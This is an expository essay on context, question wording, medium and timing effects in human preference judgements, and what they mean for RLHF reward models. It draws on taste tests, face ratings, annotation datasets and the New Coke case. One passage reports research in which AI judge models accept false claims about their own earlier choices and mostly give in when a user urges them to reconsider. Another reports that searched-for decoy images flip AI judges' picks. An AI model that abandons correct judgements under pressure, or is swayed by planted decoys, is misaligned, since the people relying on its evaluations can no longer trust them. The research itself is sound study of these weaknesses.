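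People like a soft drink more as its sugar content rises, until it becomes too sweet for them. Riskey, Parducci and Beauchamp (1979) tested whether the best-liked level stays the same when the other drinks in the set change. Participants rated drinks with different amounts of sugar on nine-point scales, for sweetness in one block of trials and for pleasantness in another. Some sets contained mostly low concentrations and others mostly high ones.

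The same drink seemed sweeter when most of the drinks in the set had little sugar, as the formula predicts. The best-liked sugar level was also lower in that set. Suppose it was 8% there and 12% in the other set. A person offered drinks with 9% and 12% sugar would probably prefer the 9% drink in the first case and the 12% drink in the second.

Riskey (1982) found a similar pattern for salt, where people tended to prefer the concentrations they judged intermediate in saltiness. To check whether the senses were adapting to the salt, he also varied the rate and method of presentation. This changed the saltiness ratings but not the size of the context effect. The pattern also appears in music. *Context effects on tempo and pleasantness judgments for Beatles songs* reports that the best-liked tempo of a song moved towards the tempos at which people had just heard it.

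Wedell and Pettibone (1999), in *Preference and the Contextual Basis of Ideals in Judgment and Choice*, tested whether such a shift can reverse preferences. In their first experiment, 102 students rated simple drawn faces, numbered by the width of the gap between the eyes. Everyone saw the same seven faces, along with seven others that had either very narrow or very wide gaps. When the other faces had narrow gaps, the mean pleasantness rating was 7.2 for face 9 and 5.7 for face 13. When they had wide gaps, the ratings were 4.8 for face 9 and 7.2 for face 13.

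A change in how the students used the scale cannot easily explain this reversal. If their impressions of the faces were the same in both sets, one group must have given the higher rating to the face it found less pleasant.

Choices also reversed in a test where another 120 students each circled the most pleasant of three faces. Everyone saw faces 9 and 13, but the third face had a very narrow gap for half the students and a very wide gap for the rest.

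| Third face | Chose face 9 | Chose face 13 | Chose the third face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very narrow gap | 76.4% | 18.2% | 5.5% |
| Very wide gap | 41.1% | 55.4% | 3.6% |

In a further experiment, 62 students chose from 96 sets of three faces, and everyone saw the same faces across the session. The third face in a set still determined whether they preferred face 9 or face 13, so the options on the screen mattered as well as the faces seen earlier. The drawings were new to the students, and Wedell and Pettibone limit their conclusion to relatively unfamiliar items. People may have firmer ideas about how a soft drink should taste or how long an email should be.

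### Decoys and irrelevant alternatives

The Bradley-Terry formula extends to sets of three or more options. The chance of choosing A is then e^a divided by the sum of the corresponding terms for all the options. That sum cancels when we divide A's chance by B's, so the ratio is always e^(a − b), whatever else is in the set. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It means that adding a third option takes votes from A and B in proportion to what they already had.

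The students' choices between faces violate this rule. With the narrow-gap face present, they chose face 9 about 4.2 times as often as face 13, but with the wide-gap face they chose it only 0.74 times as often. Face 9's score would have to be 1.4 points higher than face 13's in the first case and 0.3 points lower in the second, so no fixed pair of scores fits both. The third face acted as a decoy, an option that few people choose but that changes how they choose between the others. Bradley-Terry reward models give an answer the same reward whatever alternatives were available, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as one of their limitations.

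Trueblood et al. (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, name three well-studied effects of adding an option. Suppose people are choosing between a short, clear answer and a long, thorough one:

- **Attraction:** adding a short but less clear answer makes the short, clear one more popular, because it is now plainly better than something.
- **Similarity:** adding another long, thorough answer takes votes mainly from the existing one.
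- **Compromise:** adding an extremely long answer makes the thorough one more popular, because it is now in the middle.

The similarity effect can occur even when every annotator's preferences stay the same. Suppose half the annotators always want a short answer and half always want a long one, so each answer gets 50% of the votes. If a developer adds a near-copy of the long answer, the short one still gets 50% and the two long ones get about 25% each. The ratio of votes for the short answer to votes for the original long one rises from 1 to about 2.

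Wedell and Pettibone modelled their ratings with an ideal that depends on the set:

rating = 1 + b × e^(−c × (item − ideal)²)

The rating is highest when the item matches the ideal and falls as the item gets further from it. The constant b sets the height of the peak, and c sets how quickly the rating falls. The model also converts physical width into perceived width. Wedell and Pettibone kept everything except the ideal the same for both sets, and the model still accounted for at least 98% of the variation in the mean ratings.

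This formula predicts ratings, but the same idea also works for choices. We can keep the Bradley-Terry formula and replace the fixed scores with scores that depend on the set S:

P(A over B in set S) = 1 / (1 + e^(v(B, S) − v(A, S)))

v(item, S) = −c × (item − ideal in S)²

Suppose c is 0.1 and the ideal is 10. Face 9 then scores −0.1 and face 13 scores −0.9, so 69% of people choose face 9. If the set moves the ideal to 12, the scores swap and 31% choose face 9. To fit such a model, developers would need to know what else each annotator had seen, and preference datasets usually do not record this.

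### Evidence from AI training and AI judges

Adding an option can change the outcome of RLHF even if every annotator has a fixed ranking. Suppose 60 annotators rank three answers B, A, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them A, C, B. If a developer compares only A and B, B wins by 60 to 40. If the developer also compares both with C, A wins 140 of its 200 comparisons and B wins 120 of its 200. When all pairs appear equally often, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks items by their number of wins, so A now gets the highest score.

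*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) demonstrates this kind of reversal with synthetic preference data. When the data covered two options, the trained model almost always produced the one that the majority preferred, but when the data included a third, it almost always produced the other of the original two. An alternative method, which looks for a mix of answers that no rival would beat in an average majority vote, favoured the same answer both times. The simulated annotators did not react to the extra option, so the reversal came from how the training method pooled their preferences.

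Other experiments test AI models that make judgements. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports a test of Jev, a model that picks one option from a list. The researchers added an option and checked whether Jev's top choice changed. On a set of banking queries, it changed for 5–6% of items when they added a decoy, and for 15% when they added a paraphrase of an existing option. On contested items, the figures were 14–16% and 31%.

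The extra options had a similarity effect. A decoy resembling the wrong answer took probability from that answer and moved the log-odds towards the correct one by 0.099, which would turn an even split into about 52.5 to 47.5. The researchers also tested the hypothesis of an attraction effect, which would have moved the odds the other way, and rejected it.

*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) tests AI judges that compare generated images. Adding a worse image, called a decoy, can change which of the leading images the judge picks, even though the decoy loses to the leading images in paired comparisons, whichever image comes first. The researchers searched for decoys that worked well, so their experiment shows that judges are vulnerable but does not measure how often an ordinary bad image would change a result. This vulnerability matters for training when developers use such judges in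 place of annotators.

There is little direct evidence on human annotators. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) hypothesizes that annotators' preferences shift with the material they have been reading. It predicts that the longer they are exposed to this material, the more they will prefer answers that validate the user unconditionally. The paper notes that attributing a chatbot's emotional style to this cause would require direct evidence from annotators or controlled experiments. Differences in model design or later training could produce the same style.

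Annotators who see only two answers at a time have no third answer to act as a decoy. But they have usually just read many other pairs, and the drinks experiments suggest that earlier items can move a person's ideal. An annotator who has read twenty long answers might find a medium-length one too short. Developers who ask annotators to rank several answers at once, and then split the ranking into pairs, may get both effects in their data.

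### What test designs can correct

The previous sample seems to have a small effect on liking, and rotation cancels it out on average. Schifferstein and Kuiper (1997), in *Sequence effects in hedonic judgments of taste stimuli*, had people rate the pleasantness of 50 solutions in an hour. Ratings were slightly lower after a better-liked sample, but recent samples and answers explained at most about 8% of the variation in how far a rating was from that person's usual rating of the same solution.

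Rotating the order of samples can't remove the effect of the set as a whole. In the sweetness experiment by Schifferstein and Frijters, the previous sample had little influence, but the overall mix of weak and strong solutions had considerable influence. If every taster gets mostly sweet drinks, changing the order leaves the drinks just as sweet on average. Similarly, shuffling pairs of chatbot answers doesn't help if nearly all of the answers are long.

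Warm-up samples give people time to settle on a way of using the scale. Schifferstein and Kuiper found that this took three samples when the solutions had very different tastes, and twelve when they differed only in sugar. Some researchers argue that people can't judge more than ten samples in a session, in which case a test of similar products could end before the ratings settle. Annotators choosing between two answers have no rating scale to learn, but practice pairs would show them what range of answers to expect. If the practice answers are all excellent, though, they may lower people's opinion of what follows.

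*Persistence of context effects after training and with intensity references* (2008) compared panellists who had training, reference samples, both or neither. Contrast in their sweetness ratings persisted despite extensive training and references. In *Effects of stimulus range on judgments of sweetness intensity*, Conner, Land and Booth avoided the bias from the range of samples in a test of a lime drink. They marked the middle of the scale as the ideal sweetness and chose samples whose average rating fell close to it. This method requires researchers to know roughly where the ideal lies before the test. Zellner (2007), in *Contextual influences on liking and preference*, suggests asking people to think of the other samples as a different category.

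A fixed comparison set makes results from different sessions easier to compare. If tasters always judge a new recipe alongside the same five products, a better rating is less likely to result from worse products in the comparison. Developers could likewise mix the same reference pairs into every batch of chatbot answers. But the fixed set still influences what people like. A soft drink company that always used very sweet comparison drinks could get consistent results and still choose a recipe that is too sweet for people who usually drink less sugary drinks.

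To measure how the other items affect a judgement, researchers have to vary those items deliberately. A developer could randomly assign annotators to read mostly short or mostly long answers, then have both groups judge the same pairs in random order. If the groups chose differently, the developer would know that the surrounding answers had affected the labels, and by how much on the Bradley-Terry scale.

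## When the question shapes the answer

An annotator comparing two chatbot answers may be asked "Which is better?" or "Which is more helpful?", or may be given a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". They may read the answers or hear them. If their choice changes with the question while the answers stay the same, the label depends partly on the question. Psychologists and survey researchers have two main explanations for such changes, which have different consequences for a reward model.

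### Constructed preferences and non-attitudes

A constructed preference is one that a person puts together when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind at the time. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) describes an expectant parent buying a first stroller. The parent could reason that a heavy stroller is more stable or that a light one is easier to steer, and either thought could settle the choice. The preference the parent states may therefore depend on whether a shop assistant mentions stability or steering.

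In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes, the answers people give when they hold no view. He had found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their answers to the same questions at another time. Someone who has never thought about who should own power stations may still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and tick "agree" in spring and "disagree" in autumn.

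The parent has a reason relevant to strollers, even if another reason could have decided the choice, but the survey respondent has none. If an interviewer draws attention to one consideration, a constructed preference should move in a predictable direction, while a non-attitude should vary at random or follow something irrelevant, such as the position of the boxes. A reward model can therefore learn something about people's values from constructed preferences but not from non-attitudes.

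A constructed preference can also last. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) argues that stable preferences are compatible with theories of construction. The parent who settles on a light stroller may well want light ones from then on. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, people rated holiday destinations, made hypothetical choices between them and rated them again. The choices changed their ratings, and the change was still there 2.5 to 3 years later. But *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* cites a report of constructed preferences that faded within minutes. *The Synthesis of Preference* points out that most studies in this field never check whether their effects persist, so there is little evidence to settle the matter.

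### How experience steadies a preference

Hoeffler and Ariely argue that people construct their preferences when a kind of product is new to them and develop steadier ones with experience. They used unpleasant noises so that participants would start with no experience. Each noise had a loudness, a duration and a number of points that counted towards the listener's pay.

The 84 students first went through 20 trials. One group read descriptions of the noises, and another both read the descriptions and heard the noises. Two more groups chose between pairs of noises and heard the one they chose. In one of these groups, one noise in each pair was plainly worse, while the other group had to weigh points against discomfort. Everyone then made 45 choices among ten new noises and divided 100 points among the ten to show how much they preferred each.

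Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever a student chose a noise that they later scored below the alternative. Violations became rarer over the 45 choices. In the group that had heard the noises without choosing, they fell from 35% of the first nine choices to 21% of the last nine. Students who began with easy choices were more confident than those who began with hard ones, but no more consistent. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that the hard choices produced more stable preferences, although the difference in total violations was not significant. The confidence result is clearer, and suggests that annotators who practise on obvious pairs may become surer of their judgements without becoming more reliable.

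The second experiment tested the effect of a single choice. Of 182 students, half chose between two products and half only read about them. All then estimated how much each feature mattered to the average student, and gave a range around each estimate. Those who had chosen gave slightly narrower ranges, but the difference was only marginally significant.

In the third, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens, and then rated all six ovens used. They began to choose faster and became surer of how much each feature mattered to them. The share of choices that violated their final ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Random choices would violate the ratings about 67% of the time, so the students' choices were still not very consistent with their ratings.

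Violations may also have fallen because the later choices were made closer in time to the final ratings. Those choices would match the ratings better even if the students' preferences were drifting at a steady pace. A second set of ratings a week later would help show whether the preferences had settled.

Experience can also change what people want. Hoeffler and Ariely mention beer drinkers who start with light, sweet beers and come to prefer bitter ones. Annotators who have judged thousands of answers may likewise have steady preferences that new users don't share.

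### One person, the same answer, different ratings

Annotators often judge answers on topics they have never considered. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many of their responses are not preferences at all. They looked for evidence in PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people talked with 21 AI models and rated the answers on a slider from 1 to 100. Some people had rated exactly the same exchange more than once. The researchers sorted 44 pairs of conflicting ratings into four categories:

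| Category | Reason for the conflict | Example, with one person's ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The exchange gives no basis for a preference | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | There are several reasonable ways to judge the answer | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the answer or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
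| Genuine preference | The person has a real view that is still unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues would train on genuine preferences, discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, and improve the questions that produce constructed preferences. For artifacts, they would fix the task or screen the annotators.

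The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44 pairs, but the researchers had selected those pairs because the ratings conflicted. They began with 683 pairs of very similar exchanges, where the same person had rated both exchanges in a pair. In 136 of these pairs, or 20%, the ratings differed by at least 15 points. About half of the 136 contained answers that were not identical. The researchers kept the 44 pairs that had the same prompt, answer and AI model.

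The 25 pairs are less than 4% of the original 683. That percentage isn't the rate of non-attitudes either, because the paper doesn't report how many of the 683 were exact repeats. Consistent ratings also don't rule out non-attitudes, since a person with no view might leave the slider near the middle every time.

An appendix to the paper gives a much higher rate of inconsistency, with ratings at least 15 points apart in 55% of 43,933 pairs. The ratings in each pair appear to be for the same prompt, but not necessarily the same answer. Different answers can deserve different ratings, so the higher figure is weak evidence that people contradict themselves.

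The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. One of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the exchange, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 pairs involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a very unstable constructed preference can look just like a non-attitude.

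A contrast effect might explain even the ratings of the greeting. PRISM participants rated competing answers to the same message, so the greeting may have seemed poor beside a warmer one and excellent beside a garbled one. The person's three ratings also form three conflicting pairs, so this one person may account for three of the 44.

### The same request in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent in meaning. In the most striking case, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms". The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms".

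Ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, which is 47 of 281. Each case is one person's ratings of one pair:

| Subject of the two requests | People who rated both | Differences above 30 points | Mean ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 5 | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 20 | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 91 | 22 | 79.6 and 64.7 |

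In 71% of the 281 cases, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other. The app and reactor pairs had the most conflicts, and the difference between them matters for training. Many people changed their ratings a lot for the app, but the changes cancelled out, so the means differ by only about 1 point. For the reactor, the mean fell by 15 points, so a larger panel would still rate the two requests differently.

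However, the reactor requests may not be equivalent. The first asks how to increase reactivity rapidly, while the second asks how to maximise power output, which could sound like an engineering goal. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Nobody rated the same wording twice to provide a baseline, so we can't tell how many of the 47 large differences would have appeared even with identical wording.

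In another four pairs, the researchers judged one request more harmful than the other. People rated the request they had judged milder as more harmful by over 15 points in 31 of 392 cases (8%). Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey of 15 people, two of whom (about 13%) changed a rating by at least 15 points when only the wording changed.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's harm judgement for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. Here, "inconsistent" instead describes people whose ratings varied widely among prompts that the researchers had sorted into the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy. The researchers divided each person's variation within themes by the variation they would expect if they had grouped that person's ratings at random.

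This measure can penalise people for making sensible distinctions. Someone who gives 10 to a question about avoiding self-injury and 90 to a request for methods has widely varying ratings within one theme, and so looks less consistent than someone who gives both a 90. Neither person has rated anything twice, so the measure does not show whether they would repeat their answers.

The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half therefore makes the panel stricter, and prompts near the cut-off of 50 change from harmless to harmful. The overall mean would rise by only about half of the 13 points, because the original panel already includes the stricter annotators. Removing the most lenient half would have a similar effect even if everyone were perfectly consistent.

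The reversals come from simulations in which the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. The paper's appendix reports that the label changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. It doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. The simulations do show that the choice of annotators can change a label. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators would produce a better reward model.

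### When people defend a choice they did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Psychologists call this failure "choice blindness". *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether it also occurs when people judge AI answers.

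Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of answers. After some of the choices, they saw a new page with a single answer, labeled as the one they had selected, and a prompt to give their reasons. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91% unchallenged. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the person praised it as specific and accurate.

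AI models then classified the reasons people gave, without knowing which swaps anyone had noticed:

| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said it was not the answer they had selected | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted their original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the substituted answer | 42 | 21% |
| Gave only vague reasons, such as "Good response" | 71 | 35.5% |

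In 87 cases (43.5%), people either objected or gave reasons that still fitted their original choice. Some of them may have noticed the swap and said nothing, or remembered their reasons without looking closely at the page. The 42 cases in which the reasons fitted the substituted answer are the clearest evidence that people invented reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

We can infer little from the 91% about how many training labels are wrong. The system recorded each choice before the swap, and an ordinary annotation task would have stored that choice correctly. The experiment shows that people remember their choices poorly or aren't very committed to them. A person can have good reasons for preferring one answer and still forget which one it was, because they no longer need to know. To find out whether they would choose it again, a researcher has to show them both answers again, as in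 the three-day retest.

Choice blindness matters if developers use written reasons to check labels, since people can write plausible reasons for either answer. Wu also cites experiments in which a swap influenced people's later choices. An annotation system that displayed the wrong choice by mistake could therefore affect later labels.

Using AI judges instead of people does not reliably avoid the problem. Wu told fifteen AI models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Some of the models seemed to rely on rereading their own earlier reasons. Without those reasons, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Most models also gave in when a user urged them to reconsider, with a median rate of 91% among the thirteen that Wu tested properly.

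### What flipped labels do to a reward model

Wu also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. He used a public set of 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers and reversed the recorded preference in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. He trained two language models of different sizes as reward models and tested them on 8,552 pairs whose labels he had not changed.

The smaller model's score margin, the average lead of the preferred answer over the rejected one, fell by half when about 16% of labels were wrong. The larger model's margin fell by half at about 33%. Accuracy changed much less. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 percentage points. It reached chance level only when half the labels were wrong.

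The Bradley-Terry model accounts for much of this pattern. Suppose a share p of annotators prefer A to B, and a share s of all labels are flipped at random. The share of labels that favour A is then

(1 − s) × p + s × (1 − p) = 0.5 + (1 − 2s) × (p − 0.5)

If 95% prefer A and 16.3% of labels are flipped, 80% of the labels still favour A, but the fitted gap shrinks from 2.9 to 1.4 points. Flips narrow the margin without changing the winner, as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels. A smaller margin is therefore the correct response to noisier data. It may still weaken later training, because the penalty for moving away from the starting model would count for more relative to the scores.

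Accuracy held up partly because Wu kept the test labels unchanged. A developer's test labels usually come from the same annotators as the training labels and contain the same kinds of error. Wu's results imply that the smaller model's accuracy was about 67% with no training labels flipped and 63% with 30% flipped. If 30% of the test labels were flipped as well, the measured accuracy would be only about 55%. The developer would notice the low figure but might blame it on a difficult task.

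To see how flipped labels affect the choice of answers, Wu had an AI model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked the answer it scored highest, and a reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. Their advantage over a random pick shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. But the reward models trained on flipped labels still gave their own picks higher scores when there were more answers to choose from.

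Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins did far more damage than flipping the 30% with the largest. This is a concern because people are most likely to contradict themselves on close calls. But Wu reversed every label in the group, whereas people who have no preference and guess at random would reverse only about half. The result is closer to the effect of a shared bias among annotators that decides the close calls.

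### Changing the question while the values stay fixed

If people answer differently when the question changes, we usually can't tell whether they have no settled values or are applying the same values in another way. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues avoided this problem in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) by giving people the values. They taught participants a simple game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Participants then watched pairs of short paths and chose one from each pair.

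One reasonable way to choose is to add up the points collected along each path, which the paper calls partial return. The other is to count the points each path loses compared with the best possible play, which it calls regret. Suppose the goal is six moves away, so the best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. Path A makes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins. Path B makes three moves towards the goal.

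| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Points collected so far | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Best possible points from there | 50 − 9 = 41 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Total | 40 | 44 |
| Regret | 44 − 40 = 4 | 44 − 44 = 0 |

Path A collects 2 more points than path B, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 88% of people who judge by points collected will choose A. Path B is better by 4 points on regret, so the formula predicts that 98% of those who judge by regret will choose B. Both groups want the same thing from the game, but a developer who assumes the wrong rule would conclude that they value different things.

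Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards one rule or the other. In the first experiment, they displayed the relevant number beside each path without telling people to use it. In the second, they taught people to calculate it and tested whether the training carried over to a different game. In another, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" The others asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

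| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards points collected | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game and tested in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes, but small | Not significant |

Changing the wording had the weakest effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, neither reworded question significantly shifted people towards the intended rule, and one moved them towards a different rule. In the original game, however, reward functions learned from the reworded questions led to near-perfect play more often than those learned from the neutral question.

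These results may not transfer directly to chatbots. The two rules lead to different judgments when people judge a series of moves, but most annotators judge a single answer. The closest equivalent is a long conversation, in which a chatbot might please the user now or ask a tedious question that leads to a better result later. An annotator whose values haven't changed could then label the same replies differently depending on whether they were asked "Which reply do you prefer?" or "Which reply is the better next step?"

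### Reading and listening

A developer may also train a voice assistant on preferences that people gave while reading. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) tested whether such preferences carry over to speech. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two answers. One group read the answers and another heard a synthetic voice speak them. Each group gave each answer about nine ratings.

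The two groups preferred the same answer for 53 of the 100 prompts, close to the 50 expected by chance. Yet the average ratings within each group were fairly reliable, at 0.81 for listeners and 0.74 for readers on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the rating differences between paired answers were equally reliable, and both groups had the same underlying preferences, we would expect the groups to agree on about 78% of prompts.

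That calculation may be too generous. The reliability figures are calculated across all 200 answers, so they include differences between prompts. A panel can reliably rate the answers to one prompt above those to another and still be unsure which of two similar answers is better. A second group of readers would have been a fairer comparison, because two groups of readers would also disagree when answers are close in quality. Agreement between readers and listeners rose when Broukhim and colleagues counted only prompts with clear winners.

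Still, people did seem to judge speech differently. Both listeners and readers rated longer answers higher, but the effect was stronger for readers, who can skim. Listeners more often explained their choices with words such as "user" and "help", and readers with words such as "detail". The preferred answer changed for 68% of the prompts that made sense only after the previous message, compared with 35% of those that made sense alone.

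People's preferences can be stable and still depend on how they receive an answer. Someone may always want a detailed list on a screen and a short reply from a smart speaker. A reward model that receives only the words has to give an answer the same score in both cases, but a developer could train a separate model for each or tell one model how the user will receive the answer.

### Do shifting answers mean there is no preference?

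Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that annotation responses often may not reflect genuine preferences, while accepting that some do. A stronger conclusion would be that reward models learn no real preference at all. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Annotators' answers change with the wording, display or medium, even when the content they judge is the same.
2. A person with a real preference would give the same answer each time.
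3. The answers that reward models learn from are therefore not real preferences.
4. A reward model can learn only what is in those answers.

The first premise is true of some judgements, but the size of the effect varies greatly. Showing a number beside each path in the game clearly changed people's choices, while rewording the question had a small effect. Most ratings of equivalent PluriHarms requests stayed within 15 points.

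The second premise is wrong as stated. The players in the game had fixed values but still gave different answers, because the experimenters had led them to apply those values differently. The premise is more plausible if it covers only changes that shouldn't matter to the person, such as which answer comes first. But someone has to decide which changes those are, and the reactor requests show that this can be hard.

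The third premise generalizes from some answers to all of them. If 17% of people change a rating by more than 30 points, the other 83% do not. The fourth premise is true, but unreliable answers can still contain information about preferences. For example, Wu's smaller reward model lost less than 5 percentage points of accuracy when 30% of its labels were wrong.

Noise averages out for the two requests about the app, where individual ratings varied but the means stayed almost the same. Averaging doesn't answer the argument for the reactor requests, because the mean itself moved. A developer who randomly varied the wording could average over its effects, but would still have to decide which wordings to include.

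Another reply is that a person who chooses A 75% of the time has a preference, though a weak one. The Bradley-Terry model represents it as a gap of 1.1 points. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a leaning can be defensible, but they object that the same 75% can arise in other ways. Suppose a person chooses A 90% of the time when asked which answer is more helpful, and 60% of the time when asked which is more appropriate. If each question comes up equally often, the average is 75%. But a developer would find a gap of 2.2 points by asking only the first question, and 0.4 points by asking only the second.

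Inattention could also explain many of the conflicts, and it is the obvious explanation when someone gives 47 points to a reply that just repeats the user's words. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently. But people can pass a check and lose interest later. In a follow-up by Broukhim and colleagues, 10 of the 22 listeners in one group gave nearly the same rating to everything, even though the researchers had kept them in the analysis. Inattentive people may have real preferences that their answers don't reflect, so shorter sessions or better pay might help.

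Developers can separate some of these explanations by asking the same annotators about the same pairs again, sometimes with the original wording and sometimes with a new one. Changes in their answers under the original wording would measure inattention, guessing and other random error. Any additional changes under the new wording would be due to the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project of 10,000 annotations would cost $250.

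## When the judgement is made: first taste, full use and hindsight

A person can judge a yoghurt at the first spoonful, after finishing the pot, after a few days of eating it at home, or in the shop a month later. Sweetness that is pleasant at first may become tiresome by the end of the pot. At home, the person also learns whether the yoghurt suits their breakfast. In the shop, they have to rely on memory. These judgements can differ within a single period of use, before any slower decline in liking over many separate exposures.

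Annotators usually judge a response on first impression, like tasters rating a food after one spoonful. Perfume companies have faced a similar problem with sniff tests, in which people smell a scent briefly. *First impression versus extended usage* compares sniff tests with home tests of the same perfumes, drawing on research in France and the UK. It concludes that sniff tests can mislead and that companies should test perfume in extended use.

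### New Coke

In the early 1980s, Coca-Cola was losing market share to Pepsi, which was sweeter. Coca-Cola developed a sweeter formula and tested it on more than 190,000 people in 25 cities in the US and Canada between 1981 and 1984. According to Time's *Fiddling with the Real Thing*, 55% preferred the new drink to the old one in blind tests. When the same people knew which was which, the figure rose to 61%.

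If everyone in the programme made this comparison, the margin of error on the 55% is about 0.2 percentage points, so chance can't explain the result. But the preference was slight, with a gap of 0.2 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, and 45% of tasters preferred the old drink. Coca-Cola considered selling the new drink under a different name, but its chairman thought this would confuse the market. On April 23, 1985, the company announced that the new formula would replace the old one.

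By June, Coca-Cola's hotline was receiving 1,500 calls a day, up from 400 before the change, according to *New Coke*, a history on the company's website. Some people filled their basements with the old drink. The company brought back the original formula as Coca-Cola Classic in July, 79 days after the launch, and sold both versions.

### Three explanations for the failure

New Coke may have been pleasant in a sip but too sweet in a whole can. Carol Dollard, who had worked in product development at PepsiCo, told the writer Malcolm Gladwell that she had often seen sip tests and home tests give opposite results. She was speaking about taste tests in general and gave no figures for New Coke. Early sales also count against the explanation, since they were 8% higher than a year before, and three quarters of people surveyed said they would buy the new drink again. The common complaints in Greenwald's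 *Coca-Cola's Big Fizzle*, Time's report on the reversal in July 1985, were that the drink tasted dull, watery and like Pepsi.

Blind tests also hide the brand, and people who buy Coca-Cola may value the name and their memories of it. Greenwald reports that Gay Mullins, who led a national protest group, twice preferred the new drink in blind tests. In 1987, the Wall Street Journal surveyed 100 cola drinkers, and only two named New Coke as their favourite. When they tasted the drinks blind, it came slightly ahead of Pepsi, and many were angry to learn that they had not picked their usual brand. However, Coca-Cola's own tests had also included labelled drinks, and the labels increased the preference for the new formula, so hiding the brand can't be the whole explanation.

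The third possibility is that people resented losing the old drink. Ira Herbert, a Coca-Cola vice president, admitted that the company had not made clear enough to tasters that choosing the new formula meant giving up the original. By contrast, when Coca-Cola introduced a larger bottle in the 1950s, some customers insisted that the same drink tasted different, but they could still buy the smaller bottle. The evidence for this explanation comes largely from executives and bottlers looking back on a failure, and they may have overestimated how easy it was to foresee.

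Resentment over the loss also can't explain why Coca-Cola Classic was selling far better than the new drink by the end of 1985. Both were on sale by then, so anyone who preferred the new flavour could buy it without giving up the old one. Months of ridicule may have put people off the new drink, or its advantage in a sip may not have lasted. We can't tell which from the sales figures.

The blind test may still have correctly measured which flavour people preferred in a small cup, but Coca-Cola used the result to decide whether to withdraw a drink that people had known all their lives. Similarly, annotators say which of two answers is better, but nobody asks whether they would want all later answers to resemble the one they chose.

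### Laboratory and home ratings

Controlled experiments show more clearly how much the setting matters. In *Effects of Test Location and Sample Number on the Liking Ratings*, Yoon, Kwak and colleagues (2023) had 322 young Korean women rate almond drinks and 287 rate vegan instant noodles. Participants tasted the products either in a laboratory or at home, and in each setting some rated a single product while others rated several. The researchers compared ratings of one product that everyone had tried.

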